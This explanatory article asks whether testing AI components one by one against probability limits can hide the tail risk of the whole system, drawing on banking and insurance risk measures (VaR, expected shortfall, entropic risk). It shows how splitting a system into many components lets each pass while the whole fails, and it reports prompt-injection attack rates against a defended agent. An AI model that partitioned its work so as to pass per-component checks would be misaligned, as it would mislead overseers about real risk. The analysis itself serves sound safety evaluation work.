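# Does splitting tasks across many AI components hide aggregate tail risk?

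## What is tail risk in a system built from many AI components?

Tail risk is the probability and size of rare, very large losses. The term comes from finance, where the "tail" is the thin far end of a graph of possible losses, which shows the rare losses that could bankrupt a bank or an insurer. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also have tail risk, since they may work well on almost every occasion and do serious damage on a few. Many of these systems now consist of several models and programs that share a task, and developers can test each one separately against a safety limit. These limits do not necessarily bound the tail risk of the whole system. How far they do depends on how risk is measured and how the components fail.

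### Components, pipelines and swarms

A component is one model, agent or tool-using program that does part of a larger task and that a developer can test separately. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as searching the web, running code or sending messages.

In a pipeline, the output of one component becomes the input of the next. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives the example of a user who enters the name of a country and wants a graph of its literacy rate over five decades. One agent fetches pages from UNESCO or the World Bank, and a second writes a short program that draws the graph. If the first agent invents a number, the second may well plot it.

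A swarm consists of many agents working at the same time, often copies of one model. An insurance company might run several hundred copies of a customer-service agent, each on a different claim. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a miscommunication between agents in such a network could empty someone's bank account or merge one person's claim with another's. Real systems can combine swarms and pipelines, since each agent in a swarm may itself be a small pipeline.

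### Losses and averages

A loss is a random quantity that measures harm, with larger values being worse. Someone has to choose what it measures. For the literacy graph, Shabadi and Alur use a score for how much information the agents made up. For a drone flying between rooms, they use the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a closer pass counts as a larger loss. The loss distribution gives the probability of each possible loss, and its tail contains the largest losses.

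An average loss can hide a rare catastrophe. For example, a component that causes no harm on 99.5% of tasks and a loss of 100 on the remaining 0.5% has an average loss of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. A component that loses exactly 0.5 on every task has the same average, but the first is much more dangerous if a loss of 100 means ruin. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents. If a catastrophe of size C has probability ε and all other outcomes are nearly harmless, the average loss is about ε × C, which can look small even when C is very large.

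In *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a survey of risk measures, Royset (2022) considers the average meaningful for decisions that people repeat many times with little concern about fluctuations. The average is poorly suited to a Mars landing, which will happen only once or a few times. Royset also lists driverless cars among the cases where an average is not enough. They repeat the same task constantly, but successful journeys don't make a crash acceptable. Most AI agents are probably more like driverless cars than Mars landings.

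Average harm is also mathematically convenient. The average total harm equals the sum of the components' average harms, whether or not the components tend to fail together, so a limit on average harm is easy to divide among components. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm and limits how much each component of a system may contribute to it. A system can stay within all of those limits and still have a small chance of an enormous loss.

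### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A risk measure turns a loss distribution into one number. The average and the worst possible loss are both examples, but the worst possible loss ignores probabilities and is infinite for many common distributions, including the normal distribution. Value-at-risk and expected shortfall describe the high-loss end of the distribution and take probabilities into account. Expected shortfall always lies between the average and the worst case, but value-at-risk can fall below the average.

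Value-at-risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest loss level that the actual loss does not exceed with probability at least p. The level p is a number close to 1, such as 0.99. For a loss L,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L) = \min\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge p\}.$$

Expected shortfall (ES), which many authors call conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst 1−p share of outcomes. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, writes it as an average of the values-at-risk at all levels above p:

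$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

The component that loses 100 with probability 0.5% has a VaR of 0 at level 0.99, because its loss is zero with probability 0.995, which is more than 0.99. Its ES at the same level is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. Half of those outcomes are losses of 100 and the other half are zeros, so the ES is 50. The table compares this component with three others.

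| Loss | Average | VaR at 0.99 | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 10,000 with probability 0.5% | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 100 with probability 2% | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 with certainty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the catastrophe were a hundred times larger, the VaR would still be zero. By that measure, the component that always loses 0.5 is riskier than the one that occasionally loses 10,000. According to Tasche, one of the main criticisms of VaR is that a thin-tailed distribution and a heavy-tailed one can have the same value. ES increases with the size of the catastrophe, but it doesn't always reflect its probability. Once the probability of losing 100 passes 1%, every outcome in the worst 1% is a loss of 100, so the ES is 100 whether the probability is 2% or 20%.

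VaR can also be misleading when losses vary continuously rather than being all-or-nothing. Royset compares two such decisions whose losses have the same average and standard deviation. Losses can reach 1 under the first decision but no more than one third under the second. At level 0.8, the first looks safer because its VaR is lower (0.106 against 0.122), but its ES is much higher (0.404 against 0.230).

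Some common shorthand definitions of ES give wrong answers when losses are all-or-nothing, as many AI failures are. Shabadi and Alur also write ES as the average loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. In the example the VaR is zero, so the average includes every outcome and comes to 0.5. The glossary in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, part of the international rulebook for banks, describes ES as the average of all losses exceeding the VaR. Read literally, that definition gives 100. Only the integral gives the correct value of 50 here, though all three versions agree when the distribution has no jumps.

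### Probability limits are value-at-risk limits

Safety rules often require that the probability of harm above some level t be at most 1%. This means P(L > t) ≤ 0.01, or equivalently P(L ≤ t) ≥ 0.99. The value at risk (VaR) at 0.99 is defined as the smallest level that satisfies the second inequality, so t satisfies it exactly when the VaR is at most t. A limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold is therefore a limit on VaR, even if the rule doesn't use the term.

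Engineers have long worked with such limits under the name "probability of failure". *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalence and points out a drawback. The probability of failure counts a structure whose load exceeds its strength by 0.01 kilonewtons the same as one whose load exceeds its strength by 100 kilonewtons, and it counts a near miss as a complete success.

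One remedy is to keep the threshold t and require the ES to stay below it. This rule is stricter because the ES is never smaller than the VaR. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) uses it as a conservative substitute for a limit on failure probability in engineering design. With t = 10, the component that loses 100 with probability 0.5% passes the 1% rule but fails the ES rule, because its ES is 50.

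The older rule still has advantages. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that it is simple and intuitive, and that it does not depend on how one scores a failure, because the probability is the same whether an engineer subtracts strength from load or divides one by the other. ES needs a scale that measures how much worse one failure is than another. That scale may be obvious for a bridge, but people would have to agree on one before using ES for an AI system that might leak medical records one day and delete a database the next.

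Proposals for AI have begun to include rules that limit the probability of failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of input disturbances that testing must cover. The developer then uses statistical tests to verify that the system complies. In the terms above, this is a value-at-risk rule at level 1−δ. The paper applies the scheme to an automatic emergency braking system.

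*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models did not seem to use limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and that any thresholds they had set concerned what a model could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The framework described severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but attached no probabilities to specific risks.

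### From bank capital to AI agents

Bank regulators brought value-at-risk (VaR) into international rules in the 1990s. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from many countries agree on banking standards, wanted banks to hold capital against falls in market prices and let them calculate the amount with their own models. According to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), banks using their own models had to compute VaR every day at the 99th percentile, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days. They then had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times the average daily VaR over the past sixty business days, whichever was higher. The Committee defended the factor of three partly by pointing to weaknesses in the models: price movements often had fatter tails than the models assumed, the past was not always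 a good guide to the future, and no model adequately captured exceptional events.

According to Tasche, it became clear after a 1999 article by Artzner and colleagues that VaR was not a sound basis for allocating capital. One important reason is that the VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Mathematicians proposed ES as a replacement within a few years.

Regulators took longer, acting only after a financial crisis in which banks' trading losses exceeded the capital held against them. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) cited VaR's inability to capture tail risk and acknowledged that the old calculation had given banks an incentive to take on such risk. The committee chose ES at the 97.5% level. The final standards followed in January 2016, according to the *Revised market risk framework* (2017) from the Bank for International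 Settlements (BIS), and the current rules published by BIS keep the same level. The change makes almost no difference for a normal distribution, where ES at 97.5% and VaR at 99% are both about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, but it matters when the tail is fatter.

EU insurance regulation did not make the same change. The legal text in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, still ties an insurer's required capital to VaR at 99.5% over one year. Royset traces the spread of risk measures beyond finance into engineering design, defence planning, statistics and machine learning.

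In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to apply value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) to AI agents. Shabadi and Alur give an algorithm that chooses a pipeline with a low VaR or ES from the possible pipelines for a task. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply ES to a large group of agents that share one model, using illustrative numbers.

Pan and colleagues use a measure related to ES that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes to control an agent while it works. Their method scores each step for the harm it might do and sets a single limit for the whole workflow. Before an action, it samples several possible outputs, estimates the tail of their harm scores and compares the result with what remains of the limit, so a risky early step leaves less room for later ones. In tests with Llama3-70B, the method cut the success rate of attacks through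 the user's own prompt from 87.75% to 43.50%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 45.50% to 13.95%. When there was no attack, the defended agent performed slightly better than the undefended one. These comparisons are with an undefended agent, so they do not isolate the benefit of measuring the tail.

### The part and the whole

Suppose that a system has n components with losses L₁, …, Lₙ, and write L for the loss of the whole. A developer who tests components one at a time checks that

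$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L_i) \le t \quad \text{for every } i,$$

or the equivalent statement about probabilities. What matters to everyone who might suffer the harm is whether ρ(L) ≤ T, where ρ is a suitable risk measure and T is the most that the system as a whole may risk. The question is when the first condition guarantees the second.

What tail risk means in such a system depends partly on how the separate losses combine into L. Pan and colleagues add up the costs of the steps, and addition also suits losses such as stolen money. Shabadi and Alur take the maximum, which makes sense for their drone because a flight is as dangerous as its closest pass, and several passes at a safe distance do not add up to a collision. Other harms can't be assigned to any one component. The two fused insurance claims may be an example, if each agent handled its own messages correctly.

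Even when we know how the losses combine, separate tests can't determine the system's tail risk, because they give the distribution of each component's loss but not how often the losses occur together. Suppose two components each lose 100 with probability 0.5%, and the system's loss is the sum of theirs. The system loses 200 with probability 0.5% if they always fail together, and 100 with probability 1% if they never do, but testing each component separately gives the same results in both cases.

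Shabadi and Alur assume that agents' violations are independent when they prove that their algorithm comes close to the best available pipeline. They argue that safety, fairness and privacy depend on how an agent behaves and have little to do with whether it succeeds at the task, so one agent's violations need not affect the next agent's. But a common cause could still lead both agents to commit violations. The algorithm also tolerated a reasonable amount of correlation in their experiments, but those used video-game-like control tasks, which are very different from a system where several hundred copies of one language model handle insurance claims.

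## How can every component pass while the whole system fails?

Five components can each stay within a 1% limit on the probability of catastrophe while the system they form has a 5% probability. The probabilities add up across components, and testing each component separately doesn't measure the total. Mathematicians have studied this effect mainly in finance, where firms can use it to reduce the capital that regulators require them to hold, but in an AI system it can arise without anyone intending it.

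### Five components at 1% each

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe of size 1 and otherwise does no harm. The safety limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, which means a value-at-risk (VaR) of zero at level 0.99. The system's loss is zero with a probability of only 0.95, so its VaR at that level is 1 and it breaks the limit.

Now divide responsibility for the catastrophe among five components, so that each causes it with probability 1% and no two fail on the same occasion. A thousand runs of the system would produce about 50 catastrophes, ten from each component. For any one component,

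$$P(L_i \le 0) = 0.99, \quad\text{so}\quad \mathrm{VaR}_{0.99}(L_i) = 0,$$

and all five pass. Their total loss is still 1 with probability 5%, which means that

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{0.99}(L_1+\dots+L_5) = 1 \;>\; 0 = \mathrm{VaR}_{0.99}(L_1)+\dots+\mathrm{VaR}_{0.99}(L_5).$$

The system is just as dangerous as before. Each of the five components is exactly at the limit, but six components that each cause the catastrophe with probability 0.83% would pass with a margin. None of the five would pass under expected shortfall (ES), because each has an ES of 1 at the same level.

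The example shows that VaR is not subadditive. A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks, which lets someone check the parts separately and draw a conclusion about the whole. *Expected Shortfall*, a paper that favours ES over VaR, gives the example of a bank with several branches. If each branch has enough capital for its own risk, the regulator should be able to trust that the bank as a whole has enough. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) made subadditivity one of the four properties they expect of a sound risk measure, and VaR has the other three.

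Subadditivity can also fail when losses are independent and vary continuously. Tasche gives an example of two such losses that each have a VaR of 98 at level 0.99, which adds up to 196, while the VaR of the combined loss is about 203.2. These losses have such heavy tails that their mean is infinite. VaR is often subadditive for milder distributions, and it is subadditive at every level above one half if the losses are jointly normal. This is little reassurance about rare catastrophes, because the losses from a component that does no harm 99% of the time and ruinous harm the rest are far from normally distributed.

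### Cutting any loss into parts with zero VaR

The same method works on any positive loss, however large or likely it is. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, gives the general construction. Divide all possible outcomes into n events A₁, …, Aₙ that do not overlap, each with a probability below 1−p. This requires n to be greater than 1/(1−p), which means at least 101 events at level 0.99. Then define part i of the loss X as

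$$X_i = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } A_i \text{ happens,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Exactly one of the events happens, so the parts always add up to X. But each part is zero with probability greater than p, so its VaR is zero.

Suppose a company is certain to lose at least a million dollars next year. It sets up 101 subsidiaries and spins a wheel with 101 equal sectors to choose which one pays the entire loss. Each subsidiary has a 1 in 101 chance of paying, which is just under 1%, so its VaR at 0.99 is zero. The subsidiaries' VaRs therefore add up to zero, even though the loss is certain. The catastrophe in the earlier example needed only five parts because it happens only 5% of the time.

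Wang defines regulatory arbitrage as the measured risk of the whole minus the total measured risk of the parts. Under a subadditive measure, splitting a loss cannot lower the total measured risk. But Wang's theorem states that the regulatory arbitrage of value at risk (VaR) is infinite for every loss, which means a suitable split can make the total measured risk as low as one likes, even below zero.

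To get below zero, some of the parts must make gains. Righi and Moresco (2020), in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, write out a proof. Leaving aside the weights that they attach to the parts, it works like this. One part takes the original loss X, and k other parts bet against one another, where k is greater than 1/(1−p). They spin a wheel with k sectors. The part whose number comes up pays out m, and the other k−1 parts share the money equally. The bets cancel out, so the total loss is still X. But each part has only a 1/k chance of paying, which is too small to affect its VaR, and its VaR is therefore a gain of m/(k−1). The sum of all the VaRs is

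$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(X) - \frac{mk}{k-1},$$

which falls without limit as the stake m grows. At level 0.99 the method takes 102 parts.

This half of the theorem does not carry over to safety, because a component can't do less than no harm. If losses are never negative, their VaRs aren't either, so the lowest possible sum of the VaRs is zero. Every component still passes when that sum is zero.

### Hiding losses in a network of companies

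Real companies can sign contracts that have much the same effect as spinning a wheel to decide which subsidiary goes bankrupt. *Intragroup transfers, intragroup diversification and their risk assessment* (2015) divides outcomes in a similar way to show that VaR can allow this kind of arbitrage through transfers within a corporate group. Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, works out how far an insurer could take this arbitrage under Solvency II, the EU rules that tie an insurer's capital to VaR at 99.5%. The rules allow at most a 0.5% probability that the insurer's liabilities exceed its assets after one year, just as a limit on an AI component caps its probability of failure.

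Suppose the insurer creates a network of companies, each with its own capital requirement, and binding agreements determine which company bears the loss in each outcome. Weber proves that, with enough companies, the total requirement falls to what it would be if the best possible outcome were certain. At the 99.5% level, 200 companies are enough, because 200 × 0.5% = 100% of outcomes. A smaller network hides less, but with 20 companies the insurer can still reduce the total requirement to its VaR at 90%, so the size of the losses in the worst tenth of outcomes no longer affects the requirement.

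The result holds only if regulators add up the companies' separate requirements. If they calculated the requirement from a consolidated balance sheet, which combines the assets and liabilities of the whole network, the transfers would cancel out and the insurer would gain nothing. Solvency II essentially requires this of corporate groups, but Weber doubts that it is enough. An insurer could place some companies outside the European Economic Area, or arrange their ownership so that the network does not legally count as a group, and a rule that uses VaR gives it a reason to do so. Even with worldwide consolidation, the group could let one company default at the expense of outsiders, because each company has limited liability. Weber therefore argues for combining consolidated accounts with joint liability for the whole group.

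The AI counterpart of a consolidated balance sheet is an assessment of all the harm a system does, whichever component causes it. A developer who applied the 1% limit to its result would reject the system in the 5% example. Such an assessment is harder when different organisations run the agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), detecting and reducing failures that compound across many agents will take measures that no single party can carry out.

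### What a full set of passes guarantees

Separate passes do guarantee something about the whole system, but at a weaker level. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, prove an inequality that holds for any losses, however they depend on one another. Write pᵢ for the level at which component i has to pass. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\,1-\sum_i(1-p_i)}\Big(\sum_i L_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i \mathrm{VaR}_{p_i}(L_i).$$

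VaR is a quantile of the loss distribution, and the tail probability 1−pᵢ is the share of outcomes beyond it. The inequality means that adding VaRs requires adding their tail probabilities too. If five components each pass at level 0.99, their 1% tail probabilities add up to 5%, so the sum of their VaRs is an upper bound on the system's VaR at level 0.95, not at 0.99.

Each component's loss can exceed its VaR only in its worst 1−pᵢ share of outcomes. When no component is in its worst share, the total loss is at most the sum of the VaRs. The probability that at least one component is in its worst share is at most the sum of the tail probabilities, and it equals that sum if the components never have their worst outcomes at the same time.

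Embrechts and colleagues also show how to divide any total loss so that the two sides of the inequality are equal, as long as the tail probabilities add up to less than 1. Someone who knows only the separate test results therefore can't get a better guarantee.

For a yes-or-no catastrophe, the inequality reduces to a basic fact of probability theory. Let component i cause a catastrophe with probability qᵢ, and give the catastrophe a loss of 1. At level pᵢ = 1−qᵢ the component's VaR is zero, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. The left-hand side must then be zero too, which means that the total loss is zero with probability at least 1 − (q₁ + … + qₙ). In other words,

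$$P(\text{at least one component causes a catastrophe}) \;\le\; q_1+\dots+q_n.$$

This inequality, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. The two sides are equal when no two components ever fail on the same occasion, as in the 5% example. The table shows the probability of at least one failure when each component fails with probability 1%.

| Number of components | No two fail together | Failures are independent | All fail together |
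|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 1% |

The 5% example may look contrived because its failures never coincide, but independent failures give almost the same answer while the total is small.

With more than 100 components at 1% each, the union bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If an insurer held each of 300 copies of a customer-service agent to a 1% limit per year, the bound would be 300%. Embrechts and colleagues similarly observe that the tail probability a regulator allows each firm in an economy is typically very small, but may be large when multiplied by the number of firms.

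### Splits that nobody chose

The financial results are about people who arrange a split to reduce a requirement. Gerding (2017) describes regulatory capital arbitrage as using transactions and structures to lower the effective "tax rate" of capital rules, which can allow banks to take on more risk. A split of this kind doesn't need a single designer, though the firms involved are still responding to the rule. Embrechts and colleagues model a market in which firms trade risks and each firm cares only about its own measured risk and what it pays or receives. If all the firms use VaR, and the probability of any loss is no greater than their combined tail probabilities, the same split is a market equilibrium. Each firm bears a piece of the loss that doesn't affect its own VaR, so it won't pay anything to get rid of it.

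Splits designed to exploit VaR are also fragile. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, when the total loss varies continuously, a small error in modeling it can destroy the benefit of the best split. The five-component example has the same weakness, because all five would break the limit if each one's true probability of failure were 1.01% instead of 1%. Components that pass by a comfortable margin, like the six at 0.83%, do not have this problem.

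Engineers usually divide a task for reasons unrelated to a risk limit. In the pipeline that draws a graph of literacy rates, one agent finds web pages and another writes code because these are different jobs. But if a failure in any one component is enough to cause a catastrophe, the arithmetic is the same as if someone had deliberately divided the risk among the components.

Consider a pipeline of five components, each with a 1% chance of making a disastrous error that no later component corrects. The pipeline is safe only if all five work. The system's loss is now the maximum of the component losses instead of their sum, since two errors in the same run cause only one catastrophe. This makes no difference to the union bound, which is only about whether at least one error happens. If the errors are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

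$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

The pipeline produces a partition like Wang's if each catastrophe is attributed only to the first component that failed. With independent errors, the probabilities of a catastrophe attributed to each of the five components are about 1%, 0.99%, 0.98%, 0.97% and 0.96%. Each component's loss therefore has a VaR of zero at level 0.99, although the pipeline's total probability of catastrophe is 4.9%. The order of the components determines which one is assigned the loss, as the wheel did for the company with 101 subsidiaries.

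The outcome of separate tests also depends on what counts as a component. If the developer treats the first two components as one, the combined component fails about 2% of the time and breaks the limit, even though the same software passes when tested as two components. Embrechts and colleagues conclude that regulators who use VaR have to restrict how far a firm can break itself up. A similar restriction on AI systems would require an agreed definition of a component, but developers can divide software in many ways.

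Splitting a task, unlike splitting a financial loss, can change the total risk. In Wang and Weber's constructions, the loss stays the same and only its division changes. But suppose engineers replace a single model that fails 5% of the time with five specialised components that each fail 0.5% of the time. The probability of a catastrophe falls to at most 2.5%. The new system is safer, but its failure rate may still be well above a 1% limit, even though each component's rate is only half that limit. A developer with little time also has few reasons to improve a component that already passes, so component failure probabilities may end up close to the limit instead of far below it.

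Another objection to the analogy is that bank regulation is largely about capital, and AI agents have nothing equivalent. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, find that much of how banks manage model risk carries over to AI agents, such as keeping a register of models and reviewing their design. Capital does not carry over, for three reasons. Financial losses can be measured in money, but there is no common unit for a leaked customer record and a mistaken payment. A dollar of capital can offset a dollar of loss from any source, whereas spare capacity for human review can't undo a deletion. And a bank can make up for lost money with later income, but no reserve can bring back stolen data.

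The splitting result survives this objection because it doesn't depend on capital. It needs only a separate limit on each component's probability of failure. For yes-or-no catastrophes, it doesn't need a common unit of harm either, because the union bound applies to the probability that a catastrophe happens, regardless of its severity. The lack of capital makes the problem more serious for AI, since an insurer that has underestimated its total risk still has some money to pay claims, but there is no comparable reserve for irreversible harm.

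The danger remains even when one organisation runs all the agents and nobody there is hiding anything. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* considers agents that a single bank, energy provider or healthcare network runs under its own rules, and concludes that mismanaged deployment in a critical setting can still lead to catastrophe.

The union bound assumes that every catastrophe involves a failure of at least one component. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this isn't always true. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it by combining their abilities. Each agent then has a failure probability of zero when a developer tests it separately, and these probabilities sum to zero, but the system can still cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research with a similar argument,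 that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system even when no attacker has compromised any of them.

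## Which risk measures stay sound when risks are added up?

Limits on separate components can bound a whole system's tail risk if the risk measure is subadditive and someone adds up the components' risks instead of only comparing each one with its own threshold. Expected shortfall (ES) is subadditive, but value-at-risk (VaR) is not, nor are some measures that penalise catastrophes far more heavily than the average loss does. The bound holds for systems whose total loss is at most the sum of the component losses, so it doesn't cover harm that arises only when components interact.

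### The four axioms of coherence

Artzner and colleagues call a risk measure ρ coherent if it meets four conditions, including subadditivity, which requires that ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M) for all losses L and M. Föllmer and Weber write in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (2015) that the axiomatic approach has helped to clarify how to measure downside risk and has close links with the theory of how people choose under uncertainty.

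| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L ≤ M in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) | A component that never does more harm than another is no riskier |
| Cash invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any fixed amount c | A certain extra harm of c adds exactly c to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for λ ≥ 0 | Doubling the harm in every outcome doubles the risk |
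| Subadditivity | ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M) | Two components together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

Monotonicity extends upper bounds on the risk of a sum to pipelines whose loss is the largest component loss. If losses are never negative, the largest is at most the sum, so its risk is at most the risk of the sum.

Positive homogeneity makes the choice of unit irrelevant, since a limit of one million dollars is the same as a limit of 100 million cents. More debatably, it also makes an accident that kills 1,000 people count exactly 1,000 times as much as an equally likely accident that kills one, although a society may cope much worse with one huge disaster than with many small ones.

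Cash invariance is the hardest axiom to carry over to AI. In finance, it means that holding c dollars in reserve, which turns the loss L into L − c, lowers the risk by c. ρ(L) is therefore the amount of cash that brings the risk down to zero. This works for an agent that sometimes pays an invoice twice, because the company can set money aside. But as Nagaraj and Lee pointed out, no reserve can bring back stolen data. For that kind of harm, only half of the axiom makes sense, because adding a harm that is sure to happen increases the risk, but no reserve can be subtracted to lower it.

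The axiom is open to doubt even in finance. *Risk Sharing for Capital Requirements with Multidimensional Security Markets* (Liebrich and Svindland, 2018) gives three reasons. First, a firm can usually buy several assets, and a portfolio chosen to suit a particular loss costs less than a single all-purpose reserve. Second, converting future money into today's money can add risk when interest rates are uncertain. Third, there may be no riskless asset over long periods, which is a particular problem for insurers. *Capital allocation for cash-subadditive risk measures* (2023) weakens the axiom to account for uncertain interest rates.

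None of this affects the case for adding up component risks, which needs only two of the four axioms. If the system's loss L is at most L₁ + … + Lₙ, then

$$\rho(L) \;\le\; \rho(L_1+\dots+L_n) \;\le\; \rho(L_1)+\dots+\rho(L_n).$$

The first step uses monotonicity and the second uses subadditivity.

### Why expected shortfall is subadditive

Embrechts and Wang (2015) write in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* that many academics and risk professionals know that expected shortfall is subadditive but could not say how to prove it. One of their seven proofs starts with the case of finitely many equally likely outcomes, which takes only a few lines.

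Suppose a system of two components has 1,000 equally likely runs. At level 0.99, ES is the average of the ten largest losses. Let W be the ten runs in which the system's total loss is largest. Then

$$10\,\mathrm{ES}(L_1+L_2) \;=\; \sum_{W} L_1 + \sum_{W} L_2 \;\le\; 10\,\mathrm{ES}(L_1) + 10\,\mathrm{ES}(L_2).$$

The inequality holds because a component's losses in any ten runs can't add up to more than its own ten largest losses. Adding components one at a time extends the result to any number of them, and Embrechts and Wang extend it to arbitrary distributions by approximation.

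The same argument fails for VaR. With 1,000 equally likely runs, VaR at 0.99 is the eleventh-largest loss, and the sizes of the ten larger losses don't affect it. Adding a second component can move one of those ten into eleventh place, where it counts toward VaR.

### Worst cases over a set of probability models

Every coherent measure is a worst-case average, apart from some technical conditions on continuity. For each one there is a set 𝒬 of probability models such that

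$$\rho(L) = \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} E_Q[L].$$

Each model Q assigns its own probabilities to the outcomes. E_Q[L] is the average loss under Q, and the measured risk is the highest of these averages. Artzner and colleagues therefore described scenario-based methods as a universal way to construct coherent measures.

Righi and Moresco give the set explicitly for ES. It contains every model that multiplies the original probability of any event by at most 1/(1−p), which is 100 at level 0.99. Under the worst model in the set, a component that originally loses 100 with probability 0.5% loses it with probability 50%, so its average loss is 50, which is also its ES.

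The representation also shows why coherent measures are subadditive. The worst model for the whole system is a single model that applies to all components at once. When developers measure the components separately, each gets its own worst model, so the sum of their risks is at least as high as the risk of the whole system.

Suppose one team tests an agent that reads email and another tests an agent that makes payments. Each team considers several models of how people will use the system and reports the highest average loss under any of them. The sum of the two figures is an upper bound on the whole system's average loss under any model that both teams considered. If only the email team considered a coordinated attack, the sum may be lower than the average loss under that attack, even though each team used a coherent measure.

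Spectral measures are coherent measures that can weight different parts of the tail differently. A spectral measure is a weighted average of VaR at all levels,

$$\rho_\varphi(L)=\int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,\varphi(u)\,du,$$

where the weights φ(u) are non-negative, average to 1 and never decrease as u rises. ES at level p gives no weight to levels below p and equal weight to all levels above it. Any spectral measure is also a weighted average of ES at different levels, so, as Embrechts and Wang note, its subadditivity follows directly from that of ES.

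Spectral measures can correct a weakness of ES. For a loss of 100, ES at level 0.99 is 100 whether the probability of the loss is 2% or 5%. The average of ES at level 0.9 and ES at level 0.99, which is a spectral measure, is 60 at 2% and 75 at 5%.

The measure is coherent only if its weights never decrease as outcomes get worse. VaR fails this condition in an extreme way, since it puts all its weight on one level and none on worse outcomes.

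### Convex measures and smaller pieces

Under positive homogeneity, a loss of 20 is exactly ten times as bad as an equally likely loss of 2. Someone who thinks large disasters are worse than that needs a different kind of measure. Righi and Moresco trace convex risk measures to two papers from 2002, one by Föllmer and Schied and the other by Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin. A convex measure keeps monotonicity and cash invariance but replaces the other two axioms with a weaker condition:

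$$\rho(\lambda L+(1-\lambda)M) \;\le\; \lambda\rho(L)+(1-\lambda)\rho(M), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

Convex measures also have a representation in terms of probability models, but each model Q now carries a penalty α(Q):

$$\rho(L)=\sup_{Q}\{E_Q[L]-\alpha(Q)\}.$$

An implausible model with a large penalty affects the result only if the losses under it are large enough to outweigh the penalty.

One example is the entropic risk measure,

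$$\mathrm{Ent}_\gamma(L)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E[\exp(\gamma L)].$$

The exponential makes large losses count for much more than small ones, and a higher γ strengthens the effect. Suppose that an agent can spend up to 20 million dollars and that there is a 1% chance of a fraudster tricking it into paying out the full amount. With losses in millions and γ = 1, the entropic risk is

$$\ln(0.99+0.01\,e^{20}) \approx 15.4,$$

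which is 77 times the average loss of 0.2.

Now suppose the company replaces this agent with ten copies that can spend 2 million dollars each. They all have the same weakness, so the fraudster tricks either all of them or none, and the total loss is the same as before in every outcome. But each copy has an entropic risk of only ln(0.99 + 0.01e²) ≈ 0.062, and the ten values add up to 0.62. Every copy would pass a per-component limit of 0.1, although the original agent's risk was more than 150 times that limit.

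The general formula shows what has happened. For n equal parts,

$$n\,\mathrm{Ent}_\gamma(L/n)=\frac{n}{\gamma}\ln E[\exp(\gamma L/n)]=\mathrm{Ent}_{\gamma/n}(L).$$

Dividing the loss by n has the same effect on the total as dividing γ by n. The extra weight on large losses disappears as n grows, and the total falls towards the average loss.

| Number of equal parts | Sum of entropic risks |
|---|---|
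| 1 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| Limit | 0.20 |

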